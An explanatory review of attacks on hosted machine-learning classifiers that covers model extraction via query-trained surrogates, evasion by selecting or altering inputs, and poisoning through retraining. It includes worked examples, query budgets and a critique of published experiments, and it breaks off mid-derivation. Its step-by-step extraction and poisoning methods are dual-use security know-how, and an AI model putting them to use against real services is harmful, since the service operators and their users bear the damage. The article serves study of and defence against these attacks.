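# Surrogate-model attacks on deployed classifiers: evasion, poisoning of retraining, and defences

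## The classifier, the attacker and the three stages of the attack

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a file as malware or harmless. Many companies run classifiers as online services that let anyone send an input and get an answer, without seeing how the service arrived at it. Hiding the internals gives limited protection, because an attacker who sends enough inputs and records the answers can use them as labelled examples to train a second classifier to give the same answers. Researchers call this copy a surrogate (some papers write "substitute" or "inferred classifier") and the deployed original the target, or T for short. The attacker can study the surrogate without limit, search it for inputs that the target will get wrong, and use it to choose training data that will damage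 the target when its operator next retrains it.

Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, began with spam filters. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping it readable.

### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

Suppose a spam filter looks at only two properties, or features, of an email: x, the number of words typical of spam, and y, the number of words typical of the recipient's ordinary mail. In training, an algorithm uses emails already labelled "spam" or "legitimate" to choose a weight for each feature, so that the filter separates the two classes with few mistakes. Say it chooses 2 for x and −1 for y. The filter then computes a score, 2x − y, for each new email and labels it "spam" if the score is at or above a threshold,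 say 3, and "legitimate" if it is below. An email with four spam words and one ordinary word scores 7 and goes to the spam folder.

If we plot emails with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the line 2x − y = 3 is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Adding five ordinary words to the email above lowers its score to 2, so it crosses the boundary and reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers evaded filters in practice by misspelling the words that filters flag and padding messages with innocent ones.

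Real classifiers differ from the toy classifier mostly in size. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, used the 2,000 most frequent words in a collection of tweets as features. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, so the boundary was not a straight line. With more than two classes, a classifier typically computes one score per class and picks the highest. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, define the boundary between two neighbouring classes as the points where their scores tie for highest.

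The distance between the score and the threshold matters as much as the label, because it roughly measures the classifier's confidence. Shi and colleagues reason that a label is likely to be wrong when the score is close to the threshold and unlikely to be wrong when it is far away. Their evasion and poisoning attacks both rely on this reasoning.

### Why operators retrain, and what it lets in

Machine learning theory usually assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data, but in security work they don't. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text-based filters could not detect it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. A filter left unchanged at any point in that sequence would soon have been useless. Operators of industrial plants also retrain their attack detectors,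 because normal sensor readings drift gradually even without an attack. Some services retrain to fix their own mistakes, by letting users correct a label and adding the corrected example to the training data.

The classifier therefore learns from data that outsiders can influence. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that a classifier that keeps learning can adapt to change, but also gives an adversary a chance to shape that change, and the adversary may do so gradually enough to escape notice. In the toy filter, suppose an attacker gets many emails full of ordinary words into the training set with the label "spam". The next retraining will raise the weight on ordinary words, and the filter will start to block legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an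 attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a then widely used filter, useless.

That was a laboratory result on an old filter. There are few cases outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists an attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. It also lists a case in which someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. In both cases, the attackers relied on the system updating continuously on newly received samples.

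### Copying, evasion, poisoning

Shi and colleagues lay out the whole attack in order, against a live commercial service that labelled texts as subjective or objective.

The attacker first copies the target by sending it a set of chosen inputs and storing the label it returns for each. These input-label pairs, called queries, become the surrogate's training data. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make before cost, a rate limit or detection stops them. The free subscription in this experiment allowed 1,000 calls a day.

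The next stage is evasion, in which the attacker gets the target to mislabel an input without changing the target itself. The attacker runs candidate inputs through the surrogate, which has no rate limit, and keeps those that score close to the threshold, because the target is likely to mislabel them. For example, to get objective texts labelled as subjective, the attacker keeps the objective texts that score just on the subjective side. Many other attacks alter an input step by step until it crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. Both methods work only if the attack transfers, meaning that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target.

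Poisoning takes effect when the target is next retrained. Shi and colleagues take the inputs with the highest and lowest surrogate scores, switch their labels, and submit them as user corrections. They choose inputs far from the threshold because a switched label there is almost certainly wrong, while switching one near the threshold might correct one of the target's mistakes. They switch only a small share of the labels, since an operator can easily spot and block a user who mislabels everything.

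To copy or evade a classifier, an attacker only needs to send inputs and read the answers, which every customer can do. Poisoning also requires a way to influence the training data, such as a correction button or a public collection from which the operator draws samples. Retraining only on data that outsiders cannot alter therefore prevents poisoning but not evasion. Neither evasion nor poisoning strictly requires a surrogate, as the spam examples show, but a surrogate lets the attacker search in private and use the query budget only once.

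### The threat model

Whether an attack is realistic or a defence is effective depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model is an explicit description of that attacker. Biggio and Roli describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker may want to evade the classifier, degrade it for its legitimate users, or extract private information from it. The attacker may target a few chosen inputs or any input, and may need one particular wrong class or accept any wrong class.

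Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the parameters that training produced, such as the weights 2 and −1. A white-box attacker knows all four. An attacker with a surrogate works with estimates, marked with hats. D̂ is data collected from a similar source, and ŵ is the surrogate's parameters. If every component is an estimate, Biggio and Roli call the attack zero-knowledge or black-box.

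Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the classifier. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows at least that it detects malware, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. They also need some idea of its features, because inserting code that never runs won't affect a detector that analyses what a program does when it runs.

Capability is what the attacker can access or control. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, copying the classifier requires query access, evasion requires control of the inputs at test time, and poisoning requires control of part of the training data, with or without control of the labels. The domain also limits what the attacker can change. For example, malware modified to evade a detector must still work.

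The most important difference between attackers of a hosted classifier is what they get back from a query. The toy filter shows how large this difference is.

- With **label-only access** the target returns the class and nothing else. An email with a single spam word scores 2 and an email with a single ordinary word scores −1; both come back "legitimate", and the attacker has learned very little. They have to hunt for pairs of similar emails that fall on opposite sides of the boundary.
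- With **score access** the same two queries return 2 and −1. An attacker who has guessed that the score is a plain weighted sum now has both weights, and only the threshold is left to find.
- With **white-box access** the attacker reads off the weights and the threshold without sending anything.

Outsiders rarely have white-box access to a hosted service. Researchers still compute white-box attacks to measure the worst case, which serves as a benchmark for weaker attackers.

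An adaptive attacker knows which defence the operator has installed and changes the attack to suit it. Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge. Miller and colleagues find it plausible that an attacker knows the classifier completely, but less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of a detector running beside it. That may hold for some deployments, but it is risky to rely on. Vassilev and colleagues recount the field's record of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

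### The older vocabulary

Much of the literature uses terminology from Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks by their influence on training, how specific they are, and the kind of harm they do. Their running example was a network intrusion detector, which explains some of the definitions.

| Older word | Meaning in Barreno and colleagues | Plain equivalent | Nearest term in Vassilev and colleagues |
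|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Alters training through influence over the training data | Poisoning | Poisoning attack |
| Exploratory | Leaves training alone; probes the classifier or analyses it offline | Copying the target, or evasion | Model extraction, or evasion |
| Integrity | Intrusions pass as normal | Evasion, or poisoning that lets chosen inputs through | Integrity violation |
| Availability | So many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable | Availability poisoning, when done through training data | Availability breakdown |

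"Exploratory" is the most confusing term. Shi and colleagues use it for copying, as do Miller and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli equate it with evasion. The original definition covers both. The NIST glossary has no entry for "exploratory" or "causative". Vassilev and colleagues call copying "model extraction", classify it under privacy, and note that it is often a step toward other attacks, as it is here.

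The meaning of "availability" has also changed. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as a loss of timely and reliable access for other users, so an attack that only slowed the classifier would count, even if every label stayed correct. But they use "availability poisoning" for poisoning that degrades the classifier on all inputs, which is close to the 2006 meaning. They distinguish it from targeted poisoning, which changes the labels of a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues also gave an early example of targeted poisoning, an attack that stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. Under the 2006 scheme this is an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail, but under the NIST scheme it is an integrity violation because it is targeted.

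The 2025 edition may soon be replaced. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of a new edition dated 9 November 2026, keeps the arrangement by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions on their own, and invites comments until 18 December.

### Disagreement is not error

One judges a surrogate by comparing its labels with the target's. The disagreement rate is the share of test inputs to which two classifiers give different labels. The error rate is the share to which a classifier gives the wrong label. Computing the error rate requires the true labels, which an attacker often lacks. Shi and colleagues left out results for their evasion attack for this reason.

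A surrogate with a lower error rate can disagree with the target more often. If a target mislabels 10% of inputs, a surrogate that labels everything correctly disagrees with it on that 10%. A surrogate that reproduces all the target's labels, including its mistakes, has a 10% error rate but never disagrees with it. The first surrogate is the better classifier, but the attacker wants the second because it errs where the target errs. Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate on 5,000 labelled tweets and found that it disagreed with the target on just under 13% of the test tweets. That figure measures how closely the surrogate copied the target, not how often either classifier labelled the tweets correctly.

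The same caution applies to damage from poisoning. Suppose there are two classes, and compare a classifier before and after retraining. Wherever the two versions disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of inputs on which retraining fixed a mistake and b the share on which it introduced one. Then

disagreement rate = a + b

change in error rate = b − a

A disagreement rate of 10% could therefore mean that the error rate rose by ten percentage points, fell by ten, or stayed the same.

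Shi and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 48% after poisoning a classifier of their own, which they built from 1,107 labelled tweets. They switched the labels of 10% of another 1,000 samples. Without true labels, the disagreement rate can only constrain the error rate. Retraining cannot fix more mistakes than the old classifier made, so the share of inputs it corrects is at most the old error rate. The error rate must therefore have risen by at least 48 percentage points minus twice the old error rate. Poisoning certainly made the classifier worse if the old one was wrong on fewer than 24% of inputs; otherwise, the 48% alone does not show whether it did.

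## Building a surrogate from the target's answers

The number of queries needed to copy a target depends mainly on how complicated the target is and whether it returns scores or only labels. If the target computes a weighted sum and returns it, an attacker can often calculate the weights exactly from a few dozen queries. If the target is a neural network that returns only labels, the attacker usually settles for an approximate copy, which can take thousands of queries. Most of the research is about which inputs to send.

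### Solving for the weights

Suppose a target has two features and computes the score f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 4. It labels an input "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The attacker knows that the score has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b but doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b. They send three inputs.

- (0, 0) returns −4. Both features are zero, so b = −4.
- (1, 0) returns −3. This is w₁ + b, so w₁ = 1.
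- (0, 1) returns −3. This is w₂ + b, so w₂ = 1.

A target with d features has d weights and one constant, so an attacker can solve for all of them with d + 1 queries and get an exact copy. The inputs don't have to be realistic, but each one must add an independent equation. For example, querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would leave the second weight, w₂, unknown because the second feature is always 0.

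*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to logistic regression, a common classifier that turns the weighted sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The attacker can recover the weighted sum with f(x) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the target would return 0.018 for (0, 0), and ln(0.018/0.982) is −4 again. Across several two-class datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. A model with 40 features has 41 unknowns even if it was trained on millions of records, so the size of the training set doesn't affect the number of queries needed.

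The same researchers attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine learning service. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries, and copying one that predicted income from census data took 1,485. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, these attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. The income model was harder to copy because Amazon sorted each numerical feature into bins before scoring it, so they first had to find the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time until the output jumped. Amazon's documentation also left out some details of its models, so they guessed them, extracted a copy for each guess, and checked which copy matched the target. An attacker can reuse the same queries for every guess.

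With more than two classes, each query returns one score per class and so gives several equations. These equations are nonlinear, and the attacker solves them by adjusting the copy until its scores match the target's. This is ordinary training with scores in place of labels. The same method also works on small neural networks. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, a copy built from 1,112 queries agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs, and one built from 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%.

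Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a loan applicant is over 40, and returns the same score for every input that ends at the same leaf. Because the scores change only in jumps, the attacker has no equations to solve but can use the scores to help tell the leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and searched for the value at which the score changed, which revealed one of the tree's tests. They recovered a tree with 26 leaves from BigML, another online service, with 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features, which let them work down from the top of the tree and reduced the number of queries to 1,150.

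According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter, which makes it impractical against large networks. A network with 25 million parameters would take at least 25 million queries, or 68 years at 1,000 queries a day. The attacker must also know the target's architecture, meaning how its layers and units are arranged.

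### When only labels come back

If the target in the example returns only labels, the three queries above all return "negative" and the attacker learns almost nothing. The attacker also cannot learn the scale of the weights from labels, however many queries they send, because a target with the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 8 gives the same label as the original on every input. They can still learn the decision boundary, here the line x₁ + x₂ = 4, which is all they need to reproduce the labels.

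The attacker can find the boundary by repeated halving. Since (0, 0) is negative and (10, 0) is positive, the boundary crosses the x₁ axis between 0 and 10. The midpoint, (5, 0), is positive, so the crossing is between 0 and 5. The next midpoint, (2.5, 0), is negative, so the crossing is between 2.5 and 5. After ten halvings, the attacker knows the crossing point to within about 0.01. They then do the same on the x₂ axis and draw a line through the two points. This takes 23 queries instead of three, and the result is approximate.

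Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind on linear classifiers in 2005. Tramèr and colleagues found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy models that equation solving had copied with 41. They reduced the average to 827 with a method they call adaptive retraining, which produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. The attacker queries some random inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers, then queries new inputs close to the surrogate's own boundary, where it is least certain, and retrains.

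The next table compares their average costs with and without scores. "Match" is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target agree.

| Target | Queries with scores | Match | Queries with labels only | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% |

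Copying the models without the scores therefore took 20 to 100 times as many queries in these experiments, but was still possible. Choosing queries near the surrogate's boundary clearly worked better than choosing them at random for the logistic models, but it gave little benefit for the neural networks at the numbers of queries that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

These match rates may overstate how useful the copies are for evasion. Tramèr and colleagues measured the match both on held-out data and on inputs spread evenly over the feature space. For multiclass logistic regression, when the target returned only labels, the match was always better on the held-out data. They attribute this to real inputs tending to lie far from the boundary, where even a rough copy gives the same label as the target. An attacker planning evasion cares most about how well the copy matches near the boundary.

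### Copying as active learning

Paying people to label data is expensive, so in active learning the algorithm chooses the inputs itself and requests labels only where they will help most. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) showed that certain active learning algorithms already work as extraction attacks.

A classifier with one feature and one threshold illustrates the savings. A learner given random labelled points needs a number of them roughly proportional to 1/ε to get its error below ε. A learner that chooses its own points can find the threshold by repeated halving, which takes only about log(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed from roughly a thousand to roughly ten.

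Suppose the attacker knows which family of classifiers the target belongs to, such as linear classifiers with 64 features. An attack achieves ε-extraction with q queries and confidence γ if, for every target in the family, it uses at most q queries and, with probability at least γ, produces a copy whose error relative to the target is at most ε.

In query synthesis, an active learner can create its own inputs. Suppose such a learner for the same family needs q(ε, δ) labels to reach an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker can run this learner unchanged, sending its queries to the target instead of a human labeller. The target's answers serve as the labels, so the learner's guarantee still holds and the attacker achieves ε-extraction with q(ε, δ) queries and confidence 1 − δ. Any better query-synthesis algorithm therefore also gives a better attack, and the number of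 labels it needs is the number of queries the attack needs.

Some active learners can only choose from examples drawn from the natural distribution of the data. An attacker may not have such examples or know that distribution, so the ability to invent inputs, called query synthesis, is useful. Query synthesis is awkward with human labellers, who may have to label meaningless inputs, but an automated service will usually label anything in the right format.

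In experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 features using 900 label-only queries, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. Equation solving would need 65 queries for a model of that size, but it would also need the scores. The copy's weight vector was within 0.0001 of the target's when both were scaled to length one. The number of queries needed for an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), so making the copy ten times as precise adds a fixed number of queries instead of multiplying them by ten.

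Another attack improves on adaptive retraining for kernel support vector machines, a type of classifier with a curved boundary. At each step, the attacker generates a batch of random inputs and runs them all through the surrogate. The attacker then queries the target with only the input whose score is closest to the threshold, and retrains the surrogate. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the earlier method.

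The guarantee covers only families with a known efficient learner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give linear classifiers and a type of decision tree as examples, but not deep networks. For linear classifiers, "error" means the distance between weight vectors, and for the trees it means the disagreement rate over all possible inputs, weighted equally. Neither measure is the disagreement rate on the inputs that the target normally receives.

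### Growing a training set from a few seeds

Image classifiers are harder to copy than classifiers that take short lists of features, because almost all possible images are meaningless. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online service. They had used the service to train the network to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, and it returned only labels. Their first surrogates, trained on random noise labelled by the target, failed to learn, probably, they thought, because noise looks nothing like the images the target was built for. Collecting tens of thousands of real images would have been expensive, so they started with a few and used the surrogate to generate the rest, a method they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

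1. The attacker collects a small set of realistic inputs, the seed set S₀. Ten images of each digit are enough.
2. They send each new input x to the target and store the label T(x).
3. They train a surrogate from scratch on all the stored pairs.
4. For each stored input, they create one new input by taking a small step in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive.
5. They add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

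If S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, the update rule is

S_(ρ+1) = S_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sgn(J(x)[T(x)]) : x in S_ρ }

J(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each pixel. [T(x)] picks out the row for the class that the target gave to x. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel that affects that class score moves up or down by the same amount, λ. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

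In the two-feature example, suppose the current surrogate has the score 0.8x₁ + 1.3x₂ − 4, and the target has labelled the input (1, 2) "negative". Raising either feature makes the surrogate less confident in "negative", so both signs are −1, and a step of 0.1 gives the new input (0.9, 1.9). The attacker sends this input to the target to check whether the surrogate is right about that direction.

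Each round doubles the set, so n seeds require n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Papernot and colleagues compared two seed sets: 150 images from a standard test collection and 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The table lists each surrogate's accuracy, with query counts calculated from the formula above.

| Round | Queries, 150 collected seeds | Accuracy | Queries, 100 hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy |
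|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

With the collected seeds, the last two rounds quadrupled the number of queries but improved the surrogate by less than one percentage point. The surrogate built from hand-drawn seeds was still improving quickly when the experiment stopped.

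These accuracies are measured against the true labels, but they also limit how often each surrogate could have matched the target. MetaMind reported that the target was 94.97% accurate on held-out data, an error rate of about 5%. The better surrogate's error rate was 18.8%. If the target did equally well on the test images, the two disagreed on at least 14% of them (the difference between the error rates) and at most 24% (their sum). For the surrogate built from hand-drawn seeds, the range is 28% to 38%. Both surrogates are rough copies, but a rough copy can be enough to find inputs that fool the target, which was Papernot and colleagues' goal.

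The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate architectures against a digit classifier of their own, and after six rounds all of them were between 69% and 83% accurate. More complicated images require more queries. For a classifier of 43 types of traffic sign, they started from 1,000 seeds, which means 64,000 queries after six rounds, and their surrogate was 71.42% accurate.

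### Keeping the number of queries down

Doubling soon becomes unaffordable, since 100 seeds grow to 102,400 queries after ten rounds. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, limited the growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that each item has the same chance. For the first σ rounds, the attacker steps every input as before. After that, they draw κ inputs at random in each round and step only those. The total number of queries is then

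n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds cost 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

In their second version, they also changed the direction of the steps by switching the sign of λ every three rounds. With a positive λ, each step makes the surrogate more confident in the target's label, which usually means moving away from the boundary. In the two-feature example, a negative step would go from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.1), towards the boundary. They say alternating the sign helps because repeated steps in one direction eventually push pixels outside the valid range.

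They tested both changes on five types of digit classifier, using a neural network as the surrogate. The table shows how often the surrogate's labels matched the target's.

| Type of target | Basic method | With sign changes | With sign changes and reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
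| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

For three of the five targets, the attacker used a small fraction of the basic method's queries and got a slightly better copy. The copy was slightly worse for the support vector machine and much worse for the decision tree. Adding reservoir sampling to the sign changes lowered the match by about 3 to 12 percentage points for every type of target.

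The choice of surrogate mattered more here than network architecture had. Logistic regression was a competitive surrogate for logistic regression and support vector machine targets, and without the refinements it stopped improving after only 1,600 queries. Support vector machines worked as surrogates only for other support vector machines. They matched about 12% of the labels of the neural network and of the logistic regression, while guessing among ten digits would match about 10%.

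### A commercial text service with a daily limit

Papernot et al. and Tramèr et al. attacked models they had trained themselves, even when a company hosted the models. Shi et al. copied someone else's classifier, the DatumBox service described earlier, which labels texts as subjective or objective. They knew neither its algorithm nor its training data.

They measure disagreement separately for each class. One figure is the share of texts that the target labels subjective and the surrogate labels objective, and the other is the reverse. They tune the surrogate to minimize the larger figure, because otherwise a surrogate could do well by always giving the more common label. For the surrogate trained on 5,000 tweets, the two figures were 12.82% and 12.88%. Testing it took another 5,000 labels, and collecting all 10,000 takes ten days under the free limit of 1,000 calls a day.

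They used active learning to reduce the number of calls to the target. They trained a small surrogate on 100 labelled tweets and kept another 100 for testing. They then ran new tweets through the surrogate, sent the target only those that scored close to the surrogate's threshold, and retrained the surrogate on the enlarged set. For comparison, they trained other surrogates on the same number of randomly chosen tweets. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the disagreement on subjective and then on objective texts.

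| Training tweets | Active learning | Random choice | Disagreements in 100, active learning | Disagreements in 100, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.78%, 30.77% | same surrogate | 33 | 33 |
| 324 | 28.38%, 26.92% | 31.08%, 30.77% | 28 | 31 |
| 679 | 24.32%, 23.08% | 29.73%, 30.77% | 24 | 30 |
| 1,107 | 18.92%, 19.23% | 31.08%, 30.77% | 19 | 31 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages, which fit a test set of 74 subjective and 26 objective tweets. For example, 18.92% is 14 of 74 and 19.23% is 5 of 26.

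At 1,107 tweets, the whole advantage of active learning is therefore 12 fewer disagreements (19 instead of 31) on one test set of 100. If the two surrogates' mistakes were independent, that gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. Shi and colleagues also tuned their surrogates to do well on the test tweets, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

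The random surrogates are also a suspiciously weak comparison. Eleven times as much training data reduced their disagreements only from 33 to 31, although 5,000 tweets were enough to bring disagreement below 13%. A surrogate that labelled every tweet subjective would have had only 26 disagreements, fewer than any of the random ones, despite being wrong on every objective tweet. Active learning probably helped, since its results improved at every step and the idea works well on simpler classifiers. But the experiment is too small to show by how much, and Tramèr and colleagues saw little benefit from a similar method on neural networks.

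Active learning was also not very selective. The attackers scored 2,000 candidates to get the last 1,007 tweets, so about half of the candidates counted as "close to the threshold". Including the 100 test tweets, the final surrogate needed 1,207 labels, slightly more than one day's allowance.

### Synthetic training examples

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, attacked the same service again, using labelled examples they generated without querying the target. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples from random noise, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As both networks improve, the artificial examples become more realistic. In this version, the generator also receives a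 label and produces a matching example.

They trained the GAN on 100 labelled tweets, added its output to the training set, and tested the resulting surrogates on 500 other tweets.

| Real tweets | Synthetic examples | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 45.00% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.20% |
| 100 | 100 | 27.40% |
| 100 | 150 | 29.00% |
| 100 | 200 | 28.40% |
| 100 | 300 | 31.80% |

The best result, 27.40%, is close to the 25.80% they got by training on 3,000 real tweets. They attribute the worse results with more synthetic data to errors in the synthetic labels, which come from the generator, not the target. That is plausible, but the rise from 27.40% to 31.80% is only 22 tweets out of 500, about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance. The drop from 45.00% to 27.40% is 88 tweets, far too many to be chance.

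The cause of that drop is less clear. The GAN never queries the target, so it can't add information about the target beyond the 100 labels. It can only help the surrogate use those labels better, and the surrogate without it was using them very poorly. The per-class figures imply that the target labelled 305 of the 500 test tweets subjective. A surrogate that labelled every tweet subjective would therefore disagree with the target on 39%, less than the 45% for the surrogate trained without the GAN. A simpler remedy, such as a smaller network or a different learning algorithm, might have achieved some of the same gain.

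Both DatumBox experiments began by training a neural network on 100 labelled tweets, but the disagreement rate was 33% in 2018 and 45% in 2019. The experiments used different tweets and network sizes, and the first used 2,000 word features while the second used 1,000. The gap of 12 percentage points is as large as the advantage of active learning over random choice, so details of the set-up can matter as much as the method. The results with more tweets differ even more, with about 13% disagreement from 5,000 tweets and about 26% from 3,000.

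The GAN attack used 100 labels for training, but choosing the best amount of synthetic data required comparing the surrogates on another 500 labelled test tweets. Without some of those extra labels, an attacker would have to guess how much synthetic data to use.

All these surrogates were trained from scratch. The DatumBox ones took only word counts as input, so they had to learn from a few hundred labels that "wonderful" and "awful" both signal an opinion. An attacker today can start from a pretrained language model that already represents such similarities, and should need fewer queries to copy a simple text classifier. The query budgets from 2016 to 2019 are therefore better read as a rough upper limit for such classifiers than as an estimate of the queries needed today.

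## Using the surrogate to find inputs the target misclassifies

Researchers use "evasion" for both of the methods introduced earlier. In selection, the attacker looks for ordinary inputs that the target probably mislabels and sends them unchanged. In alteration, the attacker changes one particular input until its label changes. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) defines evasion as alteration only, where the attacker adds a little noise to move the input from one class region to another. Shi and colleagues use only selection. Selection is easier to carry out, but there is much less evidence that it works.

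### Selecting inputs near the threshold

Suppose a spam filter accurately estimates the probability p that an email is spam and always picks the more likely label. It blocks emails with p = 0.98, of which 2% are legitimate, and emails with p = 0.52, of which 48% are legitimate. Its error rate is therefore highest near the threshold of p = 0.5, though even there it misclassifies at most half of the emails.

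Many operators set a higher threshold for blocking, because losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving spam. A filter that blocks only emails with p above 0.9 delivers those with p = 0.85, and about 85% of these deliveries are mistakes. Just above the threshold, fewer than 10% of its decisions are wrong. Which side of the threshold an email falls on can therefore matter as much as its distance from the threshold.

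The side of the surrogate's decision boundary that an email falls on also determines which kind of error the attacker gets. If the filter wrongly delivers an email, that email is spam. An attacker who wants spam delivered therefore keeps emails that the surrogate narrowly labels legitimate. An attacker who wants as many errors of either kind as possible takes emails from both sides.

This rule suits an attacker who doesn't know the true labels. A spammer knows that every candidate is spam, so they would do better to keep the emails that the surrogate scores as most clearly legitimate.

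The attacker also sees only the surrogate's scores. The surrogate is trained on the target's labels, so a score near its threshold means that it can't confidently predict the target's label. The target's own score may also be near its threshold, in which case its label is likely to be wrong. But the surrogate's training data may have included few similar texts, and then the target may label the text confidently and correctly. A surrogate trained on 100 tweets must have many such gaps in its training data.

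The threshold itself can be misleading. Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate on 100 tweets and tuned its threshold to balance its disagreements with the target on the two classes. The resulting threshold was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (subjective) to 1 (objective). If the scores were accurate probabilities that the target would call a text objective, the target would call about five in six texts scoring 0.18 subjective, while the surrogate would call them all objective. The scores were probably inaccurate because the surrogate had so little training data, but in that case distance from the threshold is also a poor guide to the target's confidence.

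Neither DatumBox paper tests whether selection works, because the true labels were missing. The researchers could have had people label a few hundred tweets, half chosen near the threshold and half at random, and compared the target's error rates on the two halves. An earlier paper, *Evasion and causative attacks with adversarial deep learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2017), used the same selection rule on text and image classifiers. Its abstract reports a significant increase in errors but gives no figures. Some increase is likely, since the reasoning behind selection is sound for a good surrogate, but we don't know how large it is when the surrogate disagrees with the target on a fifth or a third of inputs.

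### The shortest way across a boundary

Selection doesn't help an attacker who needs the target to misclassify one specific input. That attacker has to alter the input, and can use the surrogate to find which changes lower the score fastest.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of times per hundred words that an email uses each of two kinds of suspicious word. The target computes x₁ + x₂ − 4 and labels the email spam if the score is above zero. The attacker's surrogate has slightly wrong weights and computes 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4. A spam message at (3, 3) scores 2 on both classifiers.

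For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

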